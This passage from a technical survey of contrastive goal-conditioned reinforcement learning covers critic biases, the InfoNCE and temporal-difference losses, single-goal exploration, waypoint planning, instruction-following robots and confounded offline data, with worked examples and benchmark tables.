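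If the agent now collects new data by always going right, the critic's estimate comes to reflect the new policy. The agent spends 73% of its time in cell 2 under that policy, so the critic's value for going right from cell 0 falls from −0.055 to log(0.667 / 0.73) = −0.090, even though the occupancy has more than doubled. One can therefore use the critic to compare actions for a given goal and dataset, but not to track the agent's progress during training.

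With a goal-conditioned policy, the data mix trajectories in which the agent pursued different goals. The critic doesn't see which goal the agent was pursuing. As Eysenbach and colleagues point out, it estimates an average:

Σ p(c | s, a) M_c(g | s, a), summed over commanded goals c

where M_c is the occupancy when the agent pursues c, and p(c | s, a) is the probability that it was pursuing c given that it took action a in state s. By contrast, the bootstrapped version of C-learning estimates M_g(g | s, a), which is what the agent needs. In practice the stored data also come from earlier versions of the policy, so the average includes those too.

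This averaging can credit an action with the effect of the goal the agent was pursuing when it took that action. Suppose that in half the trajectories the agent pursues cell 2 and always goes right, and in the other half it pursues cell 0 and always goes left. Moves to the right then occur only in trajectories headed for cell 2. In cell 0, the critic's implied occupancy of cell 2 is 0.667 for going right and 0.100 for going left, a difference of 0.567. But an agent that went left once and then always went right would have an occupancy of 0.623, so a single wrong move lowers the occupancy by only 0.044. The critic still ranks the two actions correctly here, but in other cases it could rank a slightly worse action higher just because the agent usually takes it on the way to that goal.

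To prove that contrastive RL improves the policy, Eysenbach and colleagues add a filter. Take a stretch of trajectory that begins at s and a and ends at the state used as the positive example. The filter compares the stretch's probability under the goal the agent was pursuing with its probability under the goal it actually reached. If the ratio of the two differs from 1 by more than ε, the algorithm discards the example. For a finite world and an optimal critic, the paper proves that one round of training gives a policy whose expected return for every goal is at least the old policy's return minus

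2γε / (1−γ)

The return here is an occupancy, which cannot exceed 1 in a finite world, so the guarantee is informative only if this error term is below 1. For γ = 0.99, this requires ε to be less than about 0.005. This filter is very strict because the ratio is a product over all the steps in the stretch. If the goal changed the probability of each action by 0.01%, always in the same direction, the ratio after 100 steps would be 1.01 and the filter would discard the example. The filter would mainly keep short stretches and those in which the goal hardly affected the agent's behavior, although training is meant to make behavior depend on the goal.

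In the paper's ablation, the filter sometimes hurt performance, so the main experiments omit it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the algorithm people use, and evidence that the averaging does little harm has to come from experiments.

Another error arises when episodes end in failure, such as a robot falling or crashing, a case Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) study in *Arrive and Survive*. Contrastive RL draws positive examples only from the states before the failure and rescales their weights to add up to 1. Suppose a robot reaches the goal on its next move, stays for five steps, and then falls. With γ = 0.99, its occupancy is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 0.049. But every recorded future state is at the goal, so the critic treats this robot like one that stays there forever. Li and colleagues correct the critic by giving less weight to examples from short-lived trajectories. They also train a separate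 network to predict the probability that the robot has not yet failed at a random future time drawn according to the discount, and add the logarithm of that probability to the critic's score when the actor chooses an action.

### The softmax loss and its bootstrapped version

Another version of contrastive RL replaces the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. The critic scores one true future state and many random ones, and training maximizes the softmax probability of the true one:

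exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σ exp f(s, a, gᵢ)

where g₁ is the true future state. This loss is known as InfoNCE. It cannot determine the critic completely, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The optimal critic is

f(s, a, g) = log [M(g | s, a) / (p(g) c(s, a))]

for an arbitrary positive function c. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) makes the same point about InfoNCE in general: it learns the density ratio only up to a multiplicative constant. For choosing actions, this matters because c can depend on the action. In cell 0 of the corridor, adding 0.1 to all scores for going left would not change the loss, but it would raise the score for reaching cell 2 from −0.135 to −0.035, above the −0.055 for going right.

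Eysenbach and colleagues fix this with a penalty on the square of log Σ exp f(s, a, gᵢ). With an optimal critic and B goals in the batch, the sum is roughly B/c(s, a), so the penalty pushes c toward the same value for every state and action. (The paper gives this value as 1, but counting the terms in the sum makes it B.)

Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, derive a bootstrapped version of the softmax loss, called temporal-difference (TD) InfoNCE. As in C-learning, the next state is the positive example with weight 1−γ, and random states stand in for the later future with weight γ. The importance weights are

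wᵢ = exp f(s′, a′, gᵢ) / [(1/N) Σ exp f(s′, a′, gⱼ)]

for N random states. Dividing by the average removes the unknown c, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It also makes the weights in each batch average exactly 1, whereas C-learning's weights can all become too large at once. In the corridor, for an agent in cell 1 that always goes right, the correct weights for cells 0, 1 and 2 are 0.30, 0.49 and 2.21.

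The critic in TD InfoNCE takes the commanded goal as a separate input, so it can estimate the occupancy of any state while the agent pursues any goal. This avoids averaging over commanded goals. Zheng and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true occupancy in a finite world, but their proof is for a modified loss that uses exact averages instead of sums over a batch.

### Results from 2022 and 2023

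Eysenbach and colleagues compared the binary-loss version of contrastive RL with three other methods:

- an actor-critic algorithm with hindsight relabelling;
- goal-conditioned behavioral cloning, which copies the actions that led to each goal in past trajectories;
- a density model of future states.

Each experiment used five random seeds. When the agent observed the state directly, contrastive RL was the only method to solve the hardest task, in which a robot arm moves an object from one bin to another. It also did best on two pushing tasks.

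When the agent had to work from images, contrastive RL did better than the other methods on the three harder tasks. Its success rate stayed below 50% on two of them, but the other methods made no progress. Adding standard techniques for learning from images, such as augmenting the images or training the network to reconstruct them, improved the relabelling algorithm on some tasks, but less than switching to contrastive RL did. What the agent learned could be fragile. In one pushing task, changing the object's color lowered the success rate only from 78% to 73%, but changing the table's color lowered it to zero.

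The actor learned best when trained on random goals and consistently did poorly when trained only on goals that followed the current state in the data. The paper suggests that such goals are too easy.

No version of the critic was best on every task. The softmax loss and C-learning each beat the binary loss on three tasks, but C-learning did worse on others. Adding the C-learning objective to the binary loss gave consistently strong results.

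For offline learning, the researchers used AntMaze, a set of recorded trajectories in which a four-legged robot walks through mazes. They added a term to the actor's objective to keep its actions close to the recorded ones. Zheng and colleagues later ran TD InfoNCE on the same data. Higher scores in the table are better. Implicit Q-learning is a standard offline algorithm that learns from rewards.

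| Maze and dataset | Goal-conditioned cloning | Implicit Q-learning | Contrastive RL | TD InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 65.4 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 84.9 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 60.9 | 62.2 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Medium, play | 58.1 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 86.8 |
| Medium, diverse | 67.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 82.0 |
| Large, play | 32.4 | 39.6 | 48.6 | 47.0 |
| Large, diverse | 36.9 | 47.5 | 54.1 | 55.6 |
| Mean | 53.5 | 63.0 | 67.4 | 74.7 |

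Contrastive RL beat the methods available in 2022 on five of the six datasets, and its lead was largest over cloning. Its lead over implicit Q-learning is harder to interpret because that algorithm did not relabel goals. TD InfoNCE improved on contrastive RL in the small and medium mazes, but the differences in the large ones were within the noise.

Bootstrapping should help most when no single trajectory shows the whole route. Zheng and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld. When the start and the goal never appeared in the same trajectory, TD InfoNCE combined pieces of different trajectories into a route, while contrastive RL with the softmax loss failed. In another test, where 95% of the trajectories took a long path and 5% took a short one, TD InfoNCE found the short path but contrastive RL did not.

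The same paper measured how much data each method needs to estimate occupancy. TD InfoNCE needed about 6,500 transitions to match the accuracy that contrastive RL reached with 10 million, and about 77,000 to match C-learning with 10 million. These ratios, roughly 1,500 and 130, probably overstate the difference. Every method trained for 50,000 gradient steps regardless of the amount of data, so the weaker methods may have stopped benefiting from more data long before 10 million transitions.

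Zheng and colleagues also compared the methods on simulated robot-arm tasks that the agent learned by interacting with the environment. On the harder tasks, TD InfoNCE had twice the median success rate of the strongest alternative. When observations were images, it was the only method with any real success at picking up or sliding objects, though it still struggled.

### Learning success from examples

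Bootstrapped classification can also replace the goal with a set of examples. A user who wants a robot to open a drawer could supply pictures of open drawers instead of one exact state to reach. VICE, described earlier, learns a reward from such examples and trains an agent on it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, skip the reward and train a classifier C(s, a) to predict future success directly. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), maximizes

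(1−γ) log C(s*, a*) + γw log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a))

Here s* is an example of success, a* is an action from the current policy, and s and a come from stored transitions. The weight w is the classifier's odds at the next state and action. This is the C-learning objective with the example of success in place of the next state and with no goal as an input. At the optimum, the odds are proportional to the probability that the task is solved when the clock stops. (The present state counts here, so the observer can look before the first move.)

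Examples of success do not fully determine the task, because they don't show how often each state counts as a success. By Bayes' rule,

p(success | s) = p(s | success) p(success) / p(s)

where p(s) is how often the user visited state s. RCE assumes that the user visited states as often as they occur in the robot's data. The paper gives the example of a person who puts objects away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Suppose 90% of the examples show the high shelf and 10% the low one, but the robot's data contain the high shelf 1% of the time and the low one 20%. RCE would then treat the high shelf as 180 times as likely to count as success, even if the user considers both equally good.

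A more cautious version assumes the worst case for p(s). Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best policy then minimizes the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's occupancy and the distribution of the examples:

H² = Σ (√p(s | success) − √M(s))²

where M(s) is the agent's occupancy. Such an agent tries to reach many of the examples instead of only the easiest one. This protects against mislabeled examples, but it wastes effort if reaching any one of them would do.

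The researchers tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 examples of success for each. It did better than VICE and the other methods on all seven, and only RCE made progress on picking an object from a bin or hammering a nail. It also learned an image-based reaching task even though the objects changed size between episodes, so the robot could never reproduce an example exactly. RCE failed when the researchers gave it complete expert trajectories instead of final states, which is unsurprising because most states in such a trajectory come before the task is solved. The paper also reports that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated even when the policy works well, so a user can't read them as the robot's chance of success.

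## What contrastive goal reaching achieves and where it misleads

Since 2024, researchers have found that contrastive RL can guide an agent to goals the agent has never reached, even though its critic is trained on states the agent has already reached. They have also extended it to building tall towers of blocks and to robots that follow instructions. It is less reliable on recorded data, especially if the demonstrator had information the learner lacks or if no single trajectory covers the whole route.

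### Exploring with one hard goal

In most goal-reaching algorithms, the agent practises on goals ranging from easy to hard. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), the agent collects data by always pursuing the one hard goal that the researchers care about. The method is otherwise ordinary contrastive RL with the softmax loss, and the actor still trains on many goals. The researchers had expected this to fail, because the critic's values for an unreached goal should be meaningless and nothing in the algorithm explicitly encourages exploration.

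They used three tasks with a simulated robot arm and one maze. Random actions never solved any of them, in 600,000 episodes for each arm task and 400,000 for the maze. Contrastive RL needed far fewer episodes to succeed for the first time, averaged over five random seeds:

| Task | Episodes until first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 15,895 |
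| Cross a spiral maze | 11,724 |

Before succeeding, the arm learned to move its hand to different places, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things that had little to do with the goal, such as flipping the lid over. As it began to succeed, it moved the object to new positions less often. The final success rates were higher than when the same algorithm was given easy, medium and hard goals that people had designed.

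Other algorithms did not benefit in the same way. Soft actor-critic almost never reached the goal, whether with a sparse reward, hindsight relabelling or a hand-written dense reward. A method that generates subgoals halfway to the goal had some success in the maze but almost none with the arm. The dense-reward failure is surprising because, as Liu and colleagues note, earlier work had solved these tasks with such rewards. Better tuning might have narrowed that gap.

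In one ablation, training the actor only on the hard goal made it perform worse, so the method doesn't work by specializing in that goal. In another, replacing the critic's inner product with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together made single-goal exploration ineffective. This suggests that the learned vectors matter, but the researchers could not explain why.

### Why an unreached goal can still attract the agent

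The probabilistic interpretation of the critic doesn't explain this behavior. If the goal never appears in the data, its estimated occupancy is zero after every action, so an exact critic would score every action minus infinity. The agent can explore only because the critic's errors help it.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation in two parts. The first concerns what the actor maximizes, the inner product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g). Suppose training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average vector of the states that follow:

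φ(s, a) = E[ψ(s_f)]

where s_f is a future state drawn from the occupancy. Then

φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) = E[ψ(s_f)ᵀψ(g)]

The critic's score is the average similarity between the goal's vector and the vector of a state sampled from the discounted future. By the same argument that links occupancy to the Q-function, this average is the value of a reward for similarity at every step. The agent therefore heads for states whose vectors resemble the goal's, even if those states are far from the goal.

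At first, the network gives nearly the same vector to every state, so every state resembles the goal. Training then separates the vectors of the visited states by removing the component they share. That component doesn't help distinguish the states, and because each vector has length 1, it leaves less length for the components that do. Without it, the visited states no longer resemble the goal. The unvisited states still do, so the agent goes there next. Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states along the way. Training moves their vectors toward the goal's, and the agent starts to repeat the successful route.

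Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the similarity of visited states falls to zero in a simplified setting, where the goal's vector is fixed and the goal is absent from the data. They observed the later rise in similarity in experiments but have not proved it.

An experiment on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle tested the explanation with a lookup table of vectors instead of neural networks. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most often became the least similar to the goal, and afterwards this relationship reversed. When a separate number for each pair of state and goal replaced the vectors, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. Efficient exploration therefore seems to come from the shared vectors rather than from neural networks as such. However, the table-based agent was given the result of every action, while a full agent has to guess the results of actions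 it hasn't tried.

The most direct evidence comes from changing the vectors by hand. In a maze with four rooms, the researchers gave a patch of floor the goal's own vector. The agent visited that patch much more often, and frequently detoured through it before reaching the real goal. When they gave all the states in one room the negative of the goal's vector, the agent avoided that room and found another route. They suggest using this to keep agents out of dangerous places, although a designer would have to know which places are dangerous.

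The explanation does not fully cover the 2024 results. It relies on vectors of length 1, but Liu and colleagues did not normalize theirs. When given a goal that didn't exist, the table-based agent eventually explored all four rooms, while the earlier agent got stuck in a maze heading for the goal and left many states unvisited. Bastankhah and colleagues give no guarantee on how much experience the agent needs, and in the worst case it would have to search every state.

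### Deeper networks and longer action sequences

Deeper networks also help. Wang and colleagues studied this in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that contrastive RL trained stably with more than 1,000 layers, a depth at which ordinary bootstrapped regression gave no useful learning signal. A plausible reason is that contrastive RL solves a classification problem, and *PRTS* cites evidence that classification scales better than regression across deep reinforcement learning.

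How much network depth helps depends on the task. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, from October 2026, tested different depths with its own version of contrastive learning. In an ant maze, success kept rising with depth. On a task that required a tower of eight cubes, networks with 16 and 32 layers did about equally well, and both beat shallower ones.

Changing the critic's input can sometimes work as well as adding layers. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) give the critic the next several actions instead of one, and train the actor to output a sequence of the same length. They change nothing else, including how the algorithm samples future states. On a hard ant maze, a two-layer critic given three actions matched a 16-layer critic given one.

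Across 11 simulated locomotion and navigation tasks that the agent learned by interacting, three-action sequences raised the average success rate by 93% and the time spent at the goal by 111%. On 18 offline manipulation datasets, the average success rate rose by 32% in relative terms, or about seven percentage points, to roughly 30%. Nearly all of this gain came from noisy puzzle data and from a scene with several objects. On clean cube and puzzle data, the longer sequences made no difference.

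Korniak and colleagues attribute part of the gain to better information. They gave the critic a batch of possible future states and measured how often it ranked the true one highest. On one noisy cube dataset, this accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the critic received one action along with the state than when it received only the state, and about 9.5 points higher when it received 30 actions. To check that the agent could use this information, they trained a critic on action sequences and then trained a second critic to imitate it using only the first action. An agent that used the second critic still beat ordinary contrastive RL by about 30% to 100% on three datasets.

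But a more accurate critic does not guarantee a better agent. Success on the cube task peaked at about 72% with five-action sequences and fell almost to zero with 30-action sequences, even though the 30-action critic was more accurate. The actor has to output the whole sequence, and good sequences are harder to find as they get longer. Training a five-action critic to imitate the 30-action critic brought success back up to about 50%.

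Accuracy could also rise for an unhelpful reason. If the trajectories come from someone who pursued different goals, a longer sequence of actions reveals more about which goal that person was pursuing. The critic can then predict the future better without learning more about what the actions cause, which is the same error that arises from averaging over commanded goals. The higher success rates show that at least some of the extra information was useful, but the accuracy measure does not distinguish information about the effects of actions from information about the person's goal.

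### Several clocks in a row

Longer tasks need a longer horizon, which a higher γ provides. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* tried contrastive RL with γ = 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 on long tasks, but success rates stayed low. Its own method, C-Slerp, keeps γ at 0.99 and runs several clocks one after another, using the state in which each clock stops as a waypoint toward the goal.

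The distribution of stopping times suggests why this might help. Suppose the goal is 500 moves away. One clock with γ = 0.99 stops after exactly 500 moves with probability 0.00007. Raising γ to 0.998 makes the average stopping time 500 moves and the probability 0.0007, but the most likely stopping time is still the first move. Five clocks in a row with γ = 0.99 also take 500 moves on average. Their total is exactly 500 with probability 0.0018, and it is much less likely to be very short than a single clock's stopping time.

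C-Slerp treats the waypoints as hidden variables and infers them from the current state and the goal, much as outcome-driven variational inference infers actions. It represents each state as a point on a sphere and scores a pair of states as

f(s, s⁺) = ψ(s)ᵀ R ψ(s⁺)

where R is a learned rotation. The rotation lets the score for going from A to B differ from the score for going from B to A. When the researchers removed it, the agent failed to learn. With K waypoints between the state and the goal, the journey has K+1 stages, and the score becomes

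ψ(s)ᵀ R^(K+1) ψ(g)

The planner is more likely to choose a K with a high score. It then spaces the waypoints evenly along the arc from ψ(s) to R^(K+1)ψ(g) and undoes the rotation for each one. This requires no search or additional network. The agent pursues the farthest waypoint that its critic rates as reachable and replans after a fixed number of steps. The derivation assumes that the learned critic is optimal and that the states' vectors spread evenly over the sphere.

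The researchers compared C-Slerp with five other methods on twelve simulated tasks, six of locomotion and six of block building. It had the highest success rate on most tasks and roughly matched plain contrastive RL on short ones. It was the only method to succeed on all the stacking tasks with a gripper, which used three to five cubes. It also built a tower of eight cubes, but in that task the agent had no gripper and applied forces directly to a cube of its choice. Two well-known exploration methods never completed the eight-cube tower in a billion steps.

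The number of waypoints has to adapt to the remaining distance. With a fixed number, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower. An agent that reaches the goal may also fail to stay there. In one plotted episode, a humanoid robot reached its goal in a maze, fell over and could not get up.

### Instructions as goals

PRTS, which Zhang and colleagues released in April 2026, applies contrastive RL to robots that follow written instructions. It starts from a vision-language model with about four billion parameters and trains it on 167 billion tokens of robot demonstrations and other data. The instruction replaces the goal state, so the critic scores how well an observation and a sequence of actions fit the instruction.

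This changes how the algorithm uses time. Ordinary contrastive RL draws a future state at random, but an instruction stays the same throughout a demonstration. PRTS therefore gives each moment a weight proportional to γ^(T−t), where t is the current step and T is the last one. At the optimum, the score is

(T−t) log γ + constant

With γ = 0.995, a moment 100 steps before the end scores 0.50 lower than the end itself. Zhang and colleagues interpret this score as the log occupancy of the goal, which is correct if the demonstrator always succeeds at step T and the task then stays complete. The model learns how much time a competent demonstrator still needs, but the weighting gives it no direct way to learn that an action might ruin the task.

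PRTS also never chooses actions by maximizing this score. After the first training stage, it adds a new network that learns to imitate demonstrated actions, so the contrastive loss can help only by improving the representation this network uses.

To measure the effect of the contrastive loss, the researchers trained a second version without it and compared the two in simulation. They then trained both versions on the standard LIBERO tasks and tested them on modified tasks without further training. The table shows success rates in percent.

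| Test | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, standard tasks | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus, average | 76.5 | 81.4 |
| – different starting pose of the robot | 56.1 | 72.4 |
| – sensor noise | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| LIBERO-Pro, average | 53.8 | 58.8 |
| – swapped object positions | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| – new instruction in a familiar scene | 20.1 | 31.5 |
| – different object appearance | 84.5 | 82.3 |

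The loss barely changes results on familiar tasks but adds about five points on modified ones. The gains are largest when the robot cannot just repeat a memorized movement, which is consistent with the model having learned something about progress toward a goal. The robot still fails more than two thirds of the time when it receives a new instruction in a familiar scene.

On real robots, PRTS succeeded in 95.9% of trials on 11 two-armed tasks, compared with 85.5% for π0.5, a leading earlier model. On three single-arm tasks, the rates were 90% and 75%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because the two models also differ in their architecture and original training data. PRTS without the loss was tested only in simulation, where it scored about the same as π0.5 on LIBERO-Pro and four points lower on LIBERO-Plus.

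The researchers also plotted the score during one demonstration in which a robot put two shoes in a box. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.57 under the correct instruction and stayed at or below 0.20 under an incorrect one. The incorrect instruction named objects that weren't in the scene, so a model that only matched words to objects could also have distinguished the two. The rise over time is better evidence that the score tracks progress.

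A robot can also work backwards from a demonstration to the goal. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, train an agent without rewards or demonstrations, on goals it chooses from rarely visited states. Given a single demonstration τ, the agent then infers what the demonstrator was trying to reach and pursues that goal itself. The posterior over goals is

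p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) exp(Σ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z_g)

where r_g is the reward for goal g, and Z_g measures how much reward trajectories tend to collect for that goal anyway. Suppose a demonstration earns 2 for goal A and 1.5 for goal B, but log Z is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, B is now about three times as likely as A, because reaching A takes little effort and so says little about intent. Wantlin and colleagues prove that leaving out this correction can lead to the wrong goal. They report better results than earlier methods for imitating a single demonstration. The approach does assume that one state can summarize what the demonstrator wanted, which is harder to arrange for a task such as cooking a meal.

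### Demonstrators who know more than the learner

When trained on recorded data, contrastive RL can badly overestimate how good an action is if the demonstrator could sense something that the learner can't. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, also from October 2026, illustrates this with a windy corridor beside a pool of lava. The demonstrator feels the wind and steps forward only when it is safe, so stepping forward never leads into the lava in the recordings. A learner that can't feel the wind therefore treats stepping forward as always safe, and sometimes steps into the lava.

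The critic correctly estimates what happened after the demonstrator chose to step forward, but the learner needs an estimate of what would happen if it stepped forward regardless of the wind. More data of the same kind would not help, because the recordings leave out the situations in which stepping forward is dangerous.

The proposed correction, CauCRL, starts by separating what the recordings reveal from what they don't. Let T(s, a, a′, s′) be the probability that action a would have led from s to s′ on the occasions when the demonstrator actually chose a′. The learner needs the average over all occasions:

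P(s′ | s, do a) = Σ P(a′ | s) T(s, a, a′, s′), summed over the demonstrator's actions a′

Here "do a" means the learner takes action a regardless of the hidden conditions. The recordings provide T only where a and a′ are the same. Where they differ, CauCRL uses worst-case assumptions about T.

For example, suppose the demonstrator steps forward on 70% of occasions, succeeding every time, and waits on the other 30%. A learner that always steps forward must succeed at least 70% of the time, because it does the same as the demonstrator on those occasions. It could have any success rate on the other 30%, so the cautious estimate is 0.7, while the uncorrected critic's estimate is 1.

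When actions are continuous, the demonstrator never takes exactly the same action twice, so CauCRL also assumes that similar actions have similar outcomes. It trains a model to reproduce the recorded outcomes where a and a′ agree, and to shift its predictions toward known bad states where a and a′ differ. It then generates trajectories for the current policy with this model and uses their future states, instead of the recorded ones, as the critic's positive examples. If the model captured the true worst case, the resulting occupancy would never exceed the real one, but the learned model only approximates this guarantee.

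The tests of CauCRL used three navigation tasks, with five random seeds each. Every task had a safe long route and a risky short route, which the demonstrator usually took.

| Task | Hidden danger | Contrastive RL | CauCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | Wind | 51% | 92% |
| Point maze | Swamp cells that trap the agent | 35% | 100% |
| Ant maze | Falling rocks | 63% | 82% |

The error is especially clear in the point maze. The short route crosses three cells, each dangerous 30% of the time. An agent that crosses without checking for danger gets through all three with probability 0.7³, or 34%, which is almost exactly the success rate of contrastive RL.

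One can defend contrastive RL here because the flaw is in the data. Two bootstrapping methods did no better in the point maze, succeeding 35% and 18% of the time. An agent that collected its own experience would also run into the danger and record it.

CauCRL also needs the designer to supply examples of bad states. In the ant maze, it also trained on recordings of forced crossings in which the ant ran into the rocks. The demonstrations lacked these failures, so some of the gain there may come from the additional data. Assuming the worst can also be too cautious. If the demonstrator in the example above had waited for some harmless reason, stepping forward would always be safe, but the estimate would still be 0.7.

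Even with a corrected estimate, which route is better depends on the discount factor γ. In the windy corridor, the short route takes 13 steps and the safe one about 39. If the short route succeeds 51% of the time and the agent stays at the goal after reaching it, the safe route has the higher occupancy only when γ is above about 0.975.

This error arises when the recordings leave out failures, or when they contain so few examples of an action that one lucky outcome dominates. Randomness alone does not cause it. If an action reaches the goal one time in ten and the recordings include the failures, the goal will be correspondingly rare among the future states, and the critic will give the action a low score.

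### Joining trajectories

Contrastive RL also has trouble when no single trajectory goes from the start to the goal. Suppose one trajectory leads from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the bedroom. The bedroom never appears as a future state of the kitchen, but it appears as a random negative example, so training lowers its score. A bootstrapped method can pass the value of the bedroom back to the hall and then to the kitchen, as TD InfoNCE did in the gridworld test described earlier.

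There are two replies to this objection. First, the critic could generalize, for instance by giving the hall similar vectors in both trajectories. Second, a planner can join the trajectories. C-Slerp scores a journey with one waypoint by combining its two stages, which may have appeared in different trajectories. But C-Slerp collects its own data, and the researchers leave its use with fixed recordings to future work.

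A generative model of occupancy offers another way. The flow-matching model in occupancy reward shaping learns from the occupancy recursion, so it can combine trajectories. It can also produce examples of likely future states, whereas a classifier can only score the states someone gives it, although one can use its odds to reweight stored states and estimate averages over the future. The generative model is therefore most useful when an algorithm needs the whole distribution of future states, or when the stored states cover the likely futures poorly. (PRTS and the offline agents of Korniak and colleagues use flow matching as well, but to generate actions.)

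### Where contrastive RL stands offline

The table compares contrastive RL with other methods on OGBench, the offline benchmark described earlier, using average success rates (in percent) from Korniak and colleagues. GCIQL is a goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning, and GCIVL is a related method that learns values for states instead of actions. Both learn by bootstrapping, as does HIQL, the subgoal method mentioned earlier.

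| Data | Contrastive RL | Contrastive RL, three actions | GCIVL | GCIQL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, clean | 29 | 28 | 22 | 28 | 6 |
| Cubes, noisy | 24 | 26 | 23 | 31 | 11 |
| Puzzles, clean | 29 | 28 | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Puzzles, noisy | 9 | 34 | 23 | 40 | 18 |
| Scene with several objects | 24 | 44 | 34 | 38 | 31 |
| Ant mazes, exploration data | 8 | 9 | 20 | 7 | 25 |

The comparison somewhat favors contrastive RL. The researchers copied the last three columns from the original benchmark paper, but gave contrastive RL a newer kind of policy and tuned one of its settings for each dataset. They also lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95 because this worked better, another case in which the best training horizon was shorter than the task might suggest. Even so, contrastive RL does not lead overall.

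GCIQL's lead on the puzzles comes from the smallest one, a 3 × 3 grid of buttons, where it succeeds 95% of the time on clean data, compared with 28% for contrastive RL. On the three larger puzzles with clean data, contrastive RL averages 31% and GCIQL 17%. With three-action sequences, contrastive RL is also slightly ahead on the larger puzzles with noisy data.

Contrastive RL does poorly in the ant mazes, and longer action sequences barely help it. HIQL does best there overall. In the medium maze, HIQL succeeds 37% of the time, compared with 5% for contrastive RL. In the large maze, GCIVL reaches 10% and HIQL 4%, while contrastive RL never succeeds. One likely reason is that contrastive RL can't join trajectories, but GCIQL bootstraps and never succeeds there either, so bootstrapping alone isn't enough. All these methods score zero on the task with four cubes.
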